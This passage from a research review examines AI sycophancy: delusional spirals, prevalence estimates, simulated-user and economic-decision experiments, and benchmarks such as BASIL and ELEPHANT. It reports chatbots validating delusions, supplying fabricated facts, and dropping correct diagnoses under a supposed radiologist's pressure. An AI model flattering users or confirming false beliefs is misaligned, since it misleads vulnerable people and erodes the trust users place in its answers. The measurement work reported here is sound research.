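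Spirals were much rarer for these informed users at every level of sycophancy. When between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were still significantly more common with a chatbot that could invent facts than with an impartial one. At higher levels, the flattery became obvious and users stopped trusting the chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts was more dangerous to informed users than one that could invent them, probably because selected truths leave fewer signs of bias.

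The remaining risk in the model is small, however. Someone who starts at even odds and understands how the evidence arises has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. Averaged over all the levels of sycophancy that the informed user considers possible, the rate of spirals therefore can't be much above 1%, compared with as much as 50% for the unsuspecting user. In the model, then, a warning would help a great deal, but the cases of Torres and Brooks give reason to doubt that real users discount flattery so well.

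The model also starts with a half-formed belief. If the man started at 1%, he would need a surplus of 23 suspicious facts to reach 99%, and at first he would voice the suspicion only once in a hundred turns. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a more sceptical starting point lowers the rates, though it does not change which chatbots are worse. The model can explain how an existing suspicion becomes a conviction, but not why someone would begin to suspect that the universe is false. It also leaves out sleeplessness, isolation and friends who disagree.

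### How common such conversations are

Chandra and colleagues cite the Human Line Project's count of almost 300 cases of AI psychosis. A count of known cases doesn't show how common they are, but two developers have published figures from ordinary use.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe". On the scale for distorting a user's view of reality, "moderate" includes validating questionable beliefs, while "severe" means that the AI confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. The study also looked for signs that a user had adopted the distorted belief, such as actions based on it.

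| What the developer counted | Rate |
| --- | --- |
| Claude conversations with severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% |
| Claude conversations in which a user's view of reality apparently became distorted | 0.048% |
| ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week | 0.07% |
| ChatGPT messages with such signs | 0.01% |

The ChatGPT figures are OpenAI's estimates from October 2025, as quoted by Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users around then, so 0.07% is 560,000 people a week. Anthropic's 0.076% is close to this rate but measures something different. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness, however ChatGPT answered them, while Anthropic counted conversations based on what Claude did, whether or not the user was ill.

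Anthropic's figure is also less precise than it looks. The model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, that counts as agreement even when one rated a conversation "moderate" and the other "severe". The model rated about 1,140 conversations as severe. If it wrongly gave that rating to one conversation in every 2,000, 750 of the 1,140 would be errors. Some of the others involved fabricated information but no delusion. On the other hand, the screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and the researchers judged each conversation separately, so they could not follow a belief that grew over several conversations. They say their estimate of beliefs that users actually adopted is probably a lower bound.

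Claude distorted reality most often through sycophantic validation, followed by false precision about things nobody could know, and less often through outright fabrication. In some groups of conversations, Claude answered claims of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated coincidences as proof of a conspiracy. In separate data from users who had left feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

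The figures are much higher in conversations that had already gone wrong. Business Standard (2026) describes a study of such chat logs in which over 15% of users' messages showed signs of delusional thinking, and chatbots agreed with those messages in more than half of their replies. Because the study looked at only these conversations, its figures don't measure how often conversations go wrong.

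### Testing chatbots on simulated users

Researchers can use an invented user to test how chatbots respond to delusional messages without putting anyone at risk. In one study, which 404 Media covered in April 2026, a researcher played "Lee", a withdrawn and depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude responded more cautiously, while Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusion.

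In a Georgia Tech simulation described in October 2026, an instruction not to merely agree with the user cut the number of replies that confirmed a delusion by 73.8%. For every 100 such replies without the instruction, there were about 26 with it.

Chandra and colleagues' model suggests why a partial reduction might still help considerably. They cite sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% for leading models. If a chatbot that can invent facts is sycophantic in 60% of its replies, the man's suspicion tends to keep growing once it passes 57%. If the instruction reduced sycophancy by the same 73.8%, to about 16%, there would be no such threshold. Even when he was nearly certain, he would hear slightly more innocent facts than suspicious ones. Some users would still spiral by chance, but the conversation would no longer push them towards it. This is only an illustration, because a chatbot may confirm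 delusions more or less often than it flatters people in general.

Reducing confirming replies might not reduce delusions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) points out that contradicting a delusion, the obvious alternative, is often ineffective. A person who feels dismissed might also switch to a more agreeable chatbot, and a simulation of one conversation would not capture that.

### Illness before and after the conversations

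A chatbot can agree with a delusion without having caused it. Someone who is becoming ill may talk to a chatbot for longer and raise stranger ideas, so the chatbot agrees with more of them. The transcript would look the same whether or not the agreement affected the illness.

The three cases fit more than one explanation. Soelberg's mental health had declined years earlier, so ChatGPT can't have started his troubles, though it may have worsened them or helped direct them at his mother. Torres had no such history, which makes the chatbot a more plausible cause. But people with no history of psychosis also have first episodes for other reasons. If one adult in 5,000 had a first episode each year regardless of chatbots, that would be 160,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, and some of them would discuss their new beliefs with it.

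Medical records have the same weakness. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of records at a large medical centre that linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. Of these cases, 61% were first episodes. This could mean that people are most susceptible when a delusion is new, but the evidence would be stronger if first episodes were much less common among patients who used chatbots without getting worse.

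*The Dynamics of Delusion* analyzed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots to estimate how the person and the chatbot influenced each other. A statistical model in which the influence runs both ways fitted the messages much better than one in which the person mainly drives the delusion. People had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on them lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier replies also strongly influenced its later ones, which helped keep the delusion going.

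This is the best evidence so far that users and chatbots influence each other, and it counts against the view that chatbots merely echo an illness. But a worsening illness could produce the same sequence of messages, and nobody knows what these 19 people would have believed if the chatbot had answered differently.

A decision can depend on both a person's illness and a chatbot's agreement. If a man would act on a suspicion only once he was 90% sure of it, and his illness alone would have made him 80% sure, then a chatbot that raises his certainty to 90% changes what he does. This is true even though most of his certainty came from the illness. A case report might establish that he was ill and that the chatbot agreed with him, but it can't show how sure he would have been without the chatbot.

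## Thirty economic decisions: agreeable advice that did not push people further

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, reports an experiment with 1,510 adults in the United States. The ordinary chatbot in the experiment tended to side with its users. Yet participants who initially leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together if they talked to it than if they decided alone. This is the strongest evidence so far that agreeable advice doesn't necessarily push people further in the direction they already lean.

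### Ten decisions each

The researchers collected 30 tasks, most of them standard exercises from economics. In one, a participant has $3 and decides how much to send to a stranger. The amount sent doubles but has a 10% chance of being lost on the way. In others, participants split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, estimate a tax bill, or say what they would pay for two bags of coffee. Seven of the tasks had a correct answer.

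Each participant did ten tasks. After reading each one, they said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide straight away, talk to a default chatbot first, or talk to a more sycophantic one. Every participant experienced all three conditions. Both chatbots ran on either GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, and their hidden instructions differed by one sentence, which told the more sycophantic version to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The conversations lasted about three minutes.

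To find out whether advice pushed people further, Conlon and Schwardmann labelled one direction in each task "up" (such as sending more money) and the other "down". The outcome is the gap between the average final choice of people who had leaned up and that of people who had leaned down. They divided it by the standard deviation of choices made without a chatbot, so that dollars, hours and percentages could share one scale. A chatbot changes this gap by

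(effect on people leaning up) − (effect on people leaning down).

If agreeable advice sends everyone further in their own direction, the first effect is positive, the second is negative and the gap widens.

### A one-sided chatbot and a narrower gap

The default chatbot was clearly sycophantic. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check each conversation for 201 possible points, such as the risk that the money sent to the stranger would be lost. The default chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a point in favour of a choice when the participant leaned towards that choice than when they leaned away from it. On average, 62% of the points it raised supported the participant's leaning. Human raters who checked a sample agreed with Claude's coding 79% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

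The other 38% of the points went against the participant. When one person was inclined to sign up for more paid counting jobs, the default chatbot said this could boost their earnings but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than expected. In the more sycophantic version, 77% of the points supported the participant. It told someone who wanted fewer jobs that the plan was sensible and that they should trust their instinct.

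The table gives each chatbot's effect compared with deciding alone, in standard deviations.

| | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choices of people leaning up | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Choices of people leaning down | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Gap in choices | −0.216 | −0.033 |
| Gap in confidence | −0.072 | +0.120 |

Without a chatbot, the gap in choices was 1.03 standard deviations, so the default chatbot narrowed it by about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot left it almost unchanged. Sycophancy therefore pushes people apart, but something else about the default chatbot brought them closer together by more than its sycophancy pushed them apart.

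Part of the narrowing may be an artefact of three tasks that offered only two options. Someone who would have cooperated with a partner anyway can't move any further in that direction, so any change can only narrow the gap. When the researchers replaced these choices with participants' stated certainty, the default chatbot's effect shrank to −0.141, still well below zero.

The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of them the change was at least marginally statistically significant. Only the coffee task showed a marginally significant widening. In the seven objective tasks, which had correct answers, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the default chatbot than when they decided alone.

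Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and few expected this result. While 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. The survey may have encouraged this answer by raising sycophancy first. Another 10.4% expected sycophancy to backfire, perhaps because blatant flattery would make people reconsider. A backfire would also have narrowed the gap, but then the more sycophantic chatbot should have narrowed it most.

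### How slanted advice can still inform

Conlon and Schwardmann's proposed explanation is that users expect a chatbot to take their side, so they subtract the bias they expect and learn from what remains. Their mathematical model is easiest to follow with invented numbers.

Suppose two people are deciding how much of their $3 to send. One is inclined to send $2 and the other $1. The chatbot estimates that the best amount is $1.50, but it shifts its advice 30 cents towards whatever the user already favours, so it recommends $1.80 to one person and $1.20 to the other. Both people know it does this, so they correct for the 30-cent shift and recover the $1.50 estimate. They then give that estimate a weight of 20% and their own view 80%. They end up at $1.90 and $1.10, and the gap between them has fallen from $1.00 to 80 cents.

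In general, if s is the chatbot's slant, e the slant that users expect, D the original gap and w the weight they give the advice, the gap changes by

w × [2(s − e) − D].

| Slant | Slant users expect | Advice | Final amounts | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 cents | 30 cents | $1.80 and $1.20 | $1.90 and $1.10 | $0.80 |
| 80 cents | 30 cents | $2.30 and $0.70 | $2.00 and $1.00 | $1.00 |
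| 30 cents | None | $1.80 and $1.20 | $1.96 and $1.04 | $0.92 |

The top two rows resemble the experiment. A chatbot with the usual slant narrows the gap by about a fifth, and one with an unexpectedly large slant doesn't change it, because users don't subtract enough of the slant.

The bottom row is a problem for the explanation because even people who suspect nothing move closer together, though by less. In this example, the chatbot pushes unsuspecting users apart only if its slant exceeds 50 cents, because it then recommends more than $2 to the person who favours $2. With a smaller slant, its advice still pulls each of them towards the middle. The narrower gap therefore shows that the advice contained information, but not that users corrected for its bias.

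### Do users really discount the flattery?

The models that predict harm, by Batista and Griffiths and by Chandra and colleagues, assume that users start out unsuspecting. But they also differ from Conlon and Schwardmann's in how much users can learn from an agreeable reply. In the rule-discovery analysis, agreeable examples bring users as a group no closer to the true rule, whereas in the economic tasks even a flattering chatbot could explain how tax brackets work. The experiments' results might differ because some users are more suspicious or because some chatbots give more useful information.

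Conlon and Schwardmann's main evidence that people discount a chatbot's flattery comes from comparing frequent and less frequent AI users. The default chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.29 standard deviations among participants who used AI at least weekly, compared with 0.07 among those who used it less. Frequent users may have learned how much flattery to expect.

Frequent users may instead have given the advice more weight, since they also found the conversations more useful. If they were subtracting a larger expected slant, e, the paper's formula implies that they should have the same advantage over other users with either chatbot, because e enters the formula in the same way whatever the value of s. But with the more sycophantic chatbot, the difference between the groups was only about 0.03. A larger weight, w, would increase the narrowing with the default chatbot but change little with the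 more sycophantic one, where the term in brackets is close to zero.

These subgroup comparisons are noisy, and another one supports the discounting explanation. Among people who already used AI for personal advice, the more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.12. Among everyone else, it widened the gap by 0.08, although that increase could be due to chance.

People's stated views of agreeable chatbots are evidence against the idea that they discount the advice. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, participants regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people who noticed the flattery became sceptical, while others accepted it as valid or even desirable. People might still discount advice without being able to say so. This experiment neither asked participants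 how slanted they expected the chatbot to be nor told a random half of them how slanted it was, either of which would have tested for discounting directly.

There is better evidence that information narrowed the gap. The gap tended to be smaller when conversations contained more opposing arguments or more checkable facts. The share of supporting arguments predicted its size better than agreement did, and flattery predicted it least, which fits the earlier evidence that one-sided content matters more than a friendly tone. Extra time to think probably doesn't explain the narrowing, because conversations with the more sycophantic chatbot lasted just as long but barely narrowed the gap. However, the researchers did not assign arguments or facts at random, so people who were already open to changing their minds may have prompted the chatbot to give more of them.

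### A hundred other models

The result would be less reassuring if the default chatbot were unusually balanced, so Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. These included Claude Fable 5.1 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. About 73% were less one-sided than the default chatbot, and none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version.

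The average gap shrank by 0.216 when 62% of the chatbot's points supported the user and by 0.033 when 77% did. A straight line through those two results reaches zero change at about 80%, so a chatbot more one-sided than that might push people apart. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that most current models are not one-sided enough to do so in decisions like these.

The comparison covers only each model's first reply. The two chatbots in the experiment were also rated over whole conversations, but nobody has done this for the other 102 models. Pulipaka and colleagues found that even recent models tend to give way when a user keeps pushing, so a model with a balanced first answer could become more one-sided later.

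### Whether users want more agreement

Participants in this experiment did not reward sycophancy. If users did, companies might make their models more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the default (by 0.07 points out of 5) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although that difference was only marginally significant. The researchers honoured this choice for a randomly selected 1% of participants, so it had a small consequence.

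This seems to conflict with the finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that a majority preferred an agreeable chatbot to a neutral or challenging one, but the different alternatives explain much of the conflict. People in the economic experiment were choosing between an agreeable chatbot and a still more agreeable one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, which tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, supports this reading. On a set of questions about users' opinions, the default version agreed with the user 71.7% of the time, a version told to put accuracy first 54.8%, and the most sycophantic version 89.5%. People were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with the default, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions any higher than the default.

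Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may have already found roughly the amount of agreement that people like. If so, companies would have one less reason to make models more flattering, but would also be discouraged from making them less agreeable.

The subject probably matters too. Participants could say whether they would rather discuss the current task or a later one with a chatbot. They were more interested in help with complex tasks and those with a correct answer than with moral or strategic ones. Someone who has just described a quarrel may want comfort, but praise is of little use to a person who needs a tax bill worked out.

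### Political attitudes moved the other way

Rathje and colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion from three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Hedrih, the first two experiments each had four groups. Three groups discussed a political issue with a chatbot, which either had no special instructions, was told to validate their views, or was told to challenge them. The control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The first experiment had 1,083 participants and used GPT-4o, with gun control as the political issue. The second had 1,019 participants and used GPT-5, with abortion, immigration or universal healthcare as the issue.

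*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than those of the control group.

Extremity is distance from the middle of the scale, so it is closely related to the gap in the economic experiment. If one person's support for gun control rises from 70 to 73 out of 100 and another's falls from 30 to 27, each becomes 3 points more extreme and the gap between them grows by 6. The sycophantic chatbot therefore probably pushed people on opposite sides about 5 points further apart on average.

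However, the default chatbot, which had no special instructions, did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. Rathje and colleagues had expected it to, just as most of the experts had expected the default chatbot to widen the gap in economic decisions. The two studies' findings on default chatbots are therefore more similar than their titles suggest.

| | Compared with | Ordinary model | Model told to agree |
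| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic decisions | Deciding without a chatbot | Choices moved closer together | Choices hardly changed, but confidence moved apart |
| Political attitudes | A chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity | Attitudes became more extreme and more certain |

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people how sure they were that the best choice lay above a set threshold, such as sending more than $1.50. The more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap in confidence between opposite-leaning participants by 0.12 standard deviations but hardly changed what they chose. Measuring confidence alone would therefore have overstated the chatbot's influence, though a study of choices alone would have missed its effect on confidence.

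The instructed chatbots pushed political attitudes apart but not economic choices. One likely reason is that people had more to learn about the economic tasks. Few participants had worked out how many gallons a small cola business should produce, whereas most Americans have already heard the main arguments about abortion. When a chatbot has little new to offer, there is less information to offset its slant. The instructions may also have differed in strength. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot still raised some opposing points, and a chatbot told to validate someone's politics may have raised fewer.

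Much of the apparent disagreement with other experiments comes from differences in comparison groups. The dispute experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared agreement only with criticism. Suppose people would rate themselves 5 out of 7 without advice, 4.8 after talking to a mildly agreeable chatbot and 4 after talking to a critical one. Agreement would then raise the rating by 0.8 points compared with criticism, but lower it by 0.2 compared with no advice.

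The rule-discovery experiment also had no group without a chatbot. Its default chatbot failed to help people who were already making a mistake, which is a different harm from pushing them further into it.

### Small stakes and few convictions

The economic decisions were far less serious than those about health, relationships or safety. Most could earn a participant a few dollars at most, only one task per person counted towards the bonus, and several were hypothetical. People may think less hard about a $3 bonus than about surgery, which could make them easier to influence. But they also have less reason to want a particular answer, so flattery may have had less effect.

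Hardly any of the tasks touched on a person's identity or closest relationships. The moral tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, come closest, and the evidence that the gap narrowed is weakest there. The default chatbot reduced the gap by 0.07 standard deviations in those tasks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.16 in the rest, though the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's choices in matters closer to their identity.

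The three-minute conversations also could not capture effects that build up over longer use. Each participant had ten, each about a new problem, and the chatbot had no information beyond what the participant typed. The narrowing was about as large in the last five tasks as in the first five, so an hour of repeated use made no clear difference. The study did not test a very different situation, in which someone discusses one suspicion with a chatbot for a month.

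Some people may also have moved in the opposite direction from the average. Among those leaning up, the default chatbot lowered choices by an average of 0.113 standard deviations. The average would be about the same if it lowered the choices of 80 people in 100 by 0.2 standard deviations and raised those of the other 20 by about 0.24. One person in five would have gone further in the direction they already favoured, even though the gap narrowed. The experiment can't show how many people this happened to, because nobody made the same decision both with and without a chatbot.

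People became surer of their decisions whether or not the task had a correct answer. In the 23 tasks without one, certainty rose by 0.13 standard deviations after a conversation with the default chatbot. Some of this increase may be healthy, since talking through a choice can help people work out what they want. But certainty rose by 0.20 after a conversation with the more sycophantic chatbot, which provided fewer facts and opposing points, so encouragement probably accounts for some of it. In a real decision, someone who feels surer may stop looking for other advice sooner, which this experiment can't detect because people chose immediately after the conversation.

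## Measuring whether a style changes a decision

The more sycophantic chatbot in the economic experiment made people more confident in their choices but hardly changed what they chose. Researchers studying a style can measure the model's answer, the person's belief and confidence, and the decision and its result. Each needs its own test because researchers can't infer the next from a score on one.

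### From an answer to an outcome

Suppose 1,000 patients with bad knees tell an assistant that they are leaning towards the treatment that helps half of those who take it. Tests have shown that saying this makes the assistant 30 percentage points more likely to recommend the treatment, so 300 of them get a recommendation they would not have got otherwise. Perhaps 200 of those believe it enough to raise their estimate of success, and 60 of the 200 cross the 60% threshold and go ahead. The 30-point effect on the assistant's answers therefore changes the patients' decisions by 6 points.

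The 6 can't be calculated from the 30 alone, because it also depends on where the patients started. If all 200 had started at 58%, nearly all of them might have crossed the threshold, and if they had started at 20%, perhaps none would have. The test of answers would also find no difference if an assistant gave everyone the same recommendation in a more confident voice, but that style could still change decisions.

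Outcomes are a noisy measure of how good a decision was. About 30 of the 60 patients will improve and be glad they went ahead, even though each chose an option with an expected value of −0.5. With few patients, it is therefore better to judge a decision by the evidence available at the time than by its outcome.

### The same question with and without a false cue

The standard test of whether a false cue changes a model's answer is a paired prompt. Researchers ask the model a question, then ask it again with the cue added, such as "I think the answer is X". As Ibrahim and colleagues explain, questions the model gets wrong both times cancel out when researchers subtract the first error rate from the second, which leaves the effect of the cue.

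Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, used this method on 200 diagnostic scenarios written in Turkish, half of them with an image. They gave five models three versions of each scenario, each in a new session. The first version had no cue, the second added that the finding was thought to be associated with a particular wrong diagnosis, and the third attributed that diagnosis to a radiologist. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

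| Model | No cue | Unattributed cue | Radiologist's supposed view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 57.5 | 43.5 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3 | 65.0 | 53.0 | 32.5 |
| Grok 4 | 58.5 | 50.5 | 39.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5 | 39.0 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.5 | 53.0 | 44.0 |

Gemini was the most accurate model without a cue but lost the most accuracy when a radiologist supposedly disagreed, so ordinary accuracy would have been a poor guide to which model resists pressure. The models' average stated confidence fell from 89.6% to 76.7%, but their accuracy fell further, from 58.8% to 35.5%. With the radiologist's supposed view in the prompt, the models were no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Any calibration gap between a model and its readers would add to this problem.

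Measuring the fall in accuracy misses one kind of harm. If a model was already wrong and switches to the user's wrong diagnosis, its accuracy stays the same, but the clinician now has a second opinion that seems to confirm the mistake. Geduk and colleagues counted these cases separately. In cases the models got wrong without a cue, adding the cue led to answers that matched the radiologist's supposed diagnosis between 37% and 66% of the time. As defined, this measure could include cases where the model had already chosen that diagnosis without the cue, so the cue may not explain all of the matches. The researchers also ran each prompt only once. Repeating the version without a cue would have shown how often the models change their answers by chance.

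*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tests a cue that runs through a whole conversation, which is more realistic than adding one sentence to a case description. GPT-4o-mini played a patient in 1,273 cases from a medical licensing exam. In one version, the patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the other, the patient believed in a wrong diagnosis and emphasised the facts that fitted it, but still included those that didn't. After three rounds of conversation, the model playing the doctor chose one of four answers.

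The biased patient lowered accuracy in all six models, by 7.0 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro (from 72.8% to 65.8%), 8.5 for GPT-4o and 39.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fell to the 25% expected from guessing. All six models date from 2024 or earlier. The simulated patients never wavered, which Zuo and colleagues acknowledge may overstate the effect in many ordinary consultations.

The researchers then checked whether the models' errors matched the patient's belief. With three wrong options, a third of errors would match it by chance, but the actual share ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. One third is too low a baseline, though, because the researchers gave the patient the most tempting wrong option, which models would probably choose more often than the others even with a neutral patient. The share of errors that fell on that option in the neutral conversations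 would have been a fairer baseline. Using it would probably not change the conclusion for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose share is so far above one third, but it could remove much of the excess for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The study also had a reasoning model, o1-mini, make the final diagnosis from another model's finished conversations. When o1-mini questioned the patients itself, bias lowered its accuracy by only 2.1 points. When it read GPT-3.5 Turbo's conversations, bias lowered its accuracy by 14.8 points (from 78.5% to 63.7%). The patient's belief had apparently shaped GPT-3.5 Turbo's conversations, and a stronger model could not fully undo that afterwards. A test that scores only the final answer can't show whether an error arose in the conversation or in the diagnosis.

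### When changing an answer is reasonable

The test shows how badly false authority can mislead a model, but part of what it counts as sycophancy may be sensible deference, because a radiologist's opinion is evidence. Suppose a model is choosing between two diagnoses and is 75% sure of the right one, so the odds are 3 to 1. If a radiologist who is right 90% of the time prefers the other, the model should multiply those odds by 0.1/0.9, which makes them 1 to 3. A model that reasoned perfectly would then switch to the wrong answer. A real radiologist would seldom be wrong about such cases, since the two specialists who set the correct diagnoses for the Turkish study agreed on 193 of the 200 before discussing them.

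Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, offer a way to separate the two. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome X given some evidence E under three conditions. The first prompt contains no opinion, the second adds that a named stranger believes X, and the third replaces the stranger with "I". If the model is only treating an opinion as evidence, the stranger's should count about as much as the user's. The extra shift for the user is

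log[p(user) / (1 − p(user))] − log[p(stranger) / (1 − p(stranger))],

where p(stranger) is the model's estimate of X with the second prompt and p(user) is its estimate with the third. In words, it is the log of the odds when the user holds the belief minus the log of the odds when a stranger does.

For the knee, let X be that the treatment works and E a finding on the patient's scan.

| What the prompt includes | Model's estimate | Odds |
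| --- | --- | --- |
| The scan finding only | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| The finding, and a stranger who believes the treatment will work | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| The finding, and a user who believes the treatment will work | 80% | 4 to 1 |

The total shift is log 4 − log 2 = 0.69, but the part due to the user is log 4 − log 3 = 0.29. A researcher using an ordinary paired prompt would have attributed all 0.69 to sycophancy.

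The difference was large for some of the models that Atwell and colleagues tested on moral judgments, cultural norms and forecasts of how conversations would end. A stranger's opinion shifted GPT-4o-mini's estimates by 0.323, and attributing the opinion to the user added only 0.075, for a total of 0.398. For Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, attributing the opinion to the user accounted for almost all of the shift of about 1.16. A shift of 0.075 raises an estimate from 50% to 52%, and a shift of 1.16 raises it from 50% to 76%.

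BASIL also tests whether agreeing with the user makes a model's beliefs less consistent. Researchers ask the model how likely X is beforehand, and how likely the evidence would be if X were true or false. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate that the model should reach:

P*(X | E) = P(E | X)P(X) / [P(E | X)P(X) + P(E | not X)P(not X)].

If the model gives the treatment a 50% chance and says that the finding appears in 60% of patients who respond and 30% of those who don't, P* is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.15) = 67%. Averaged over n cases, the error added by the user is

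√[Σ(P* − p(user))² / n] − √[Σ(P* − p(stranger))² / n].

In the knee example, that is 0.13 − 0.08 = 0.05. But sycophancy can reduce this error too. If the model had moved too little on the evidence and said 60% when the opinion was a stranger's, a user's hopes might push it to 67%, where it should be. Atwell and colleagues found this pattern in their data and describe the models as right for the wrong reason. The measure tests consistency rather than truth, so it works for moral questions, but a model with consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong.

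Neither formula determines how much weight a user's opinion deserves. If a patient knows things about her knee that she hasn't typed, her opinion deserves more weight than a stranger's. P* leaves out the user's opinion, so a model that gives it reasonable weight would still count as wrong.

A good score on the user's share can also mislead. Training Llama 3.2 1B to give more consistent estimates reduced the extra shift for users from 1.163 to 0.120, but increased the shift for a stranger's opinion from about zero to 0.657. The gap between users and strangers narrowed largely because the model's estimates began to shift for strangers too.

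### Several behaviours under one name

Two collections of tests cover a wider range of behaviour. One of them, SycophancyEval, contains the tests that Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, such as asking the model "Are you sure?" and requesting feedback on work the user claims to like.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ELEPHANT, a test that covers advice, where there is often no correct answer. The test is based on the sociological idea of face, the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others. GPT-4o marks whether each answer validates the user, avoids plain guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem. The models accepted the framing in 90% of answers, but people did so in 60% of theirs, so a model's raw rate means little without the human rate for comparison.

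The current version also has a test of moral sycophancy that needs no human adviser for comparison. Researchers give a model the same quarrel twice, told once from each side, and ask each time whether the narrator was at fault. Clearing both narrators can mean that the model sides with whoever is speaking, but a model that guessed at random between the two answers would also clear both in a quarter of cases and blame both in another quarter. Researchers can therefore tell flattery from guessing by comparing how often a model clears both narrators with how often it blames both.

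*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, by Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini on both collections. The versions differed only in their hidden instructions. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Accuracy first | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge, no user opinion | 53.0 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Correct after a user repeatedly argues for a wrong answer | 81.9 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 8.7 |
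| Kinder feedback when the user likes the work (50 is neutral) | 65.2 | 94.7 | 91.6 | 90.4 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 20.3 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 71.6 |
| Clears both sides of a quarrel | 19.4 | 24.6 | 40.7 | 62.7 |

The general knowledge test did not distinguish the versions, much as standard tests did not detect the damage from warmth training. On the other tests, the order of the versions varied. The default version was far better than the strongly sycophantic one at keeping to correct answers, but at least as quick to praise work that the user liked. The default version's 24.6% on quarrels is also what coin-tossing would produce, so that score alone does not show flattery.

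Different tests can reverse a ranking. Cheng and colleagues found Gemini 1.5 Flash the least sycophantic of eight models on ELEPHANT, while an earlier test of factual agreement had ranked it the most sycophantic. It is therefore incomplete to say that one model is more sycophantic than another without specifying the behaviour. None of these scores measures one-sided evidence. To measure that, researchers have to count the points that support the user, as in the economic experiment.

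### What approval ratings can measure

Naveed and Fain then let people talk to the four versions. In one study, 200 participants discussed three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default, and their trust in it at 3.73, compared with 4.26. The strongly sycophantic version's ratings did not differ detectably from the default's, even though it had kept to the correct answer only 8.7% of the time under pressure.

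The accuracy scores came from factual questions and the ratings came from debates with no correct answer, so the ratings don't prove that people prefer wrong answers. The accuracy-first instructions also called for directness and no unnecessary praise, so participants may have disliked the manner, the disagreement or both.

Opinions changed in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions (p = 0.671). But with about 50 people per version and three discussions each, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. The 37% figure also doesn't show which way opinions moved. People moved further from the neutral point in 28.3% of discussions with the default version and 19.0% with the accuracy-first version, although the researchers did not test that difference.

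Similarly, the average change in confidence did not differ significantly between versions, but confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the default. The overall comparison became borderline after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.056). If the pattern is real, an assistant that disagrees makes a minority of people less sure without moving the average much. It is impossible to say whether those people were right to be less sure about a question such as the four-day week.

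In a second study, 198 people revised emails after getting feedback from one version of the assistant. Those with the accuracy-first version added the most text, but the final emails did not differ detectably in quality. A less pleasant assistant was therefore not measurably more useful for this task, though the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

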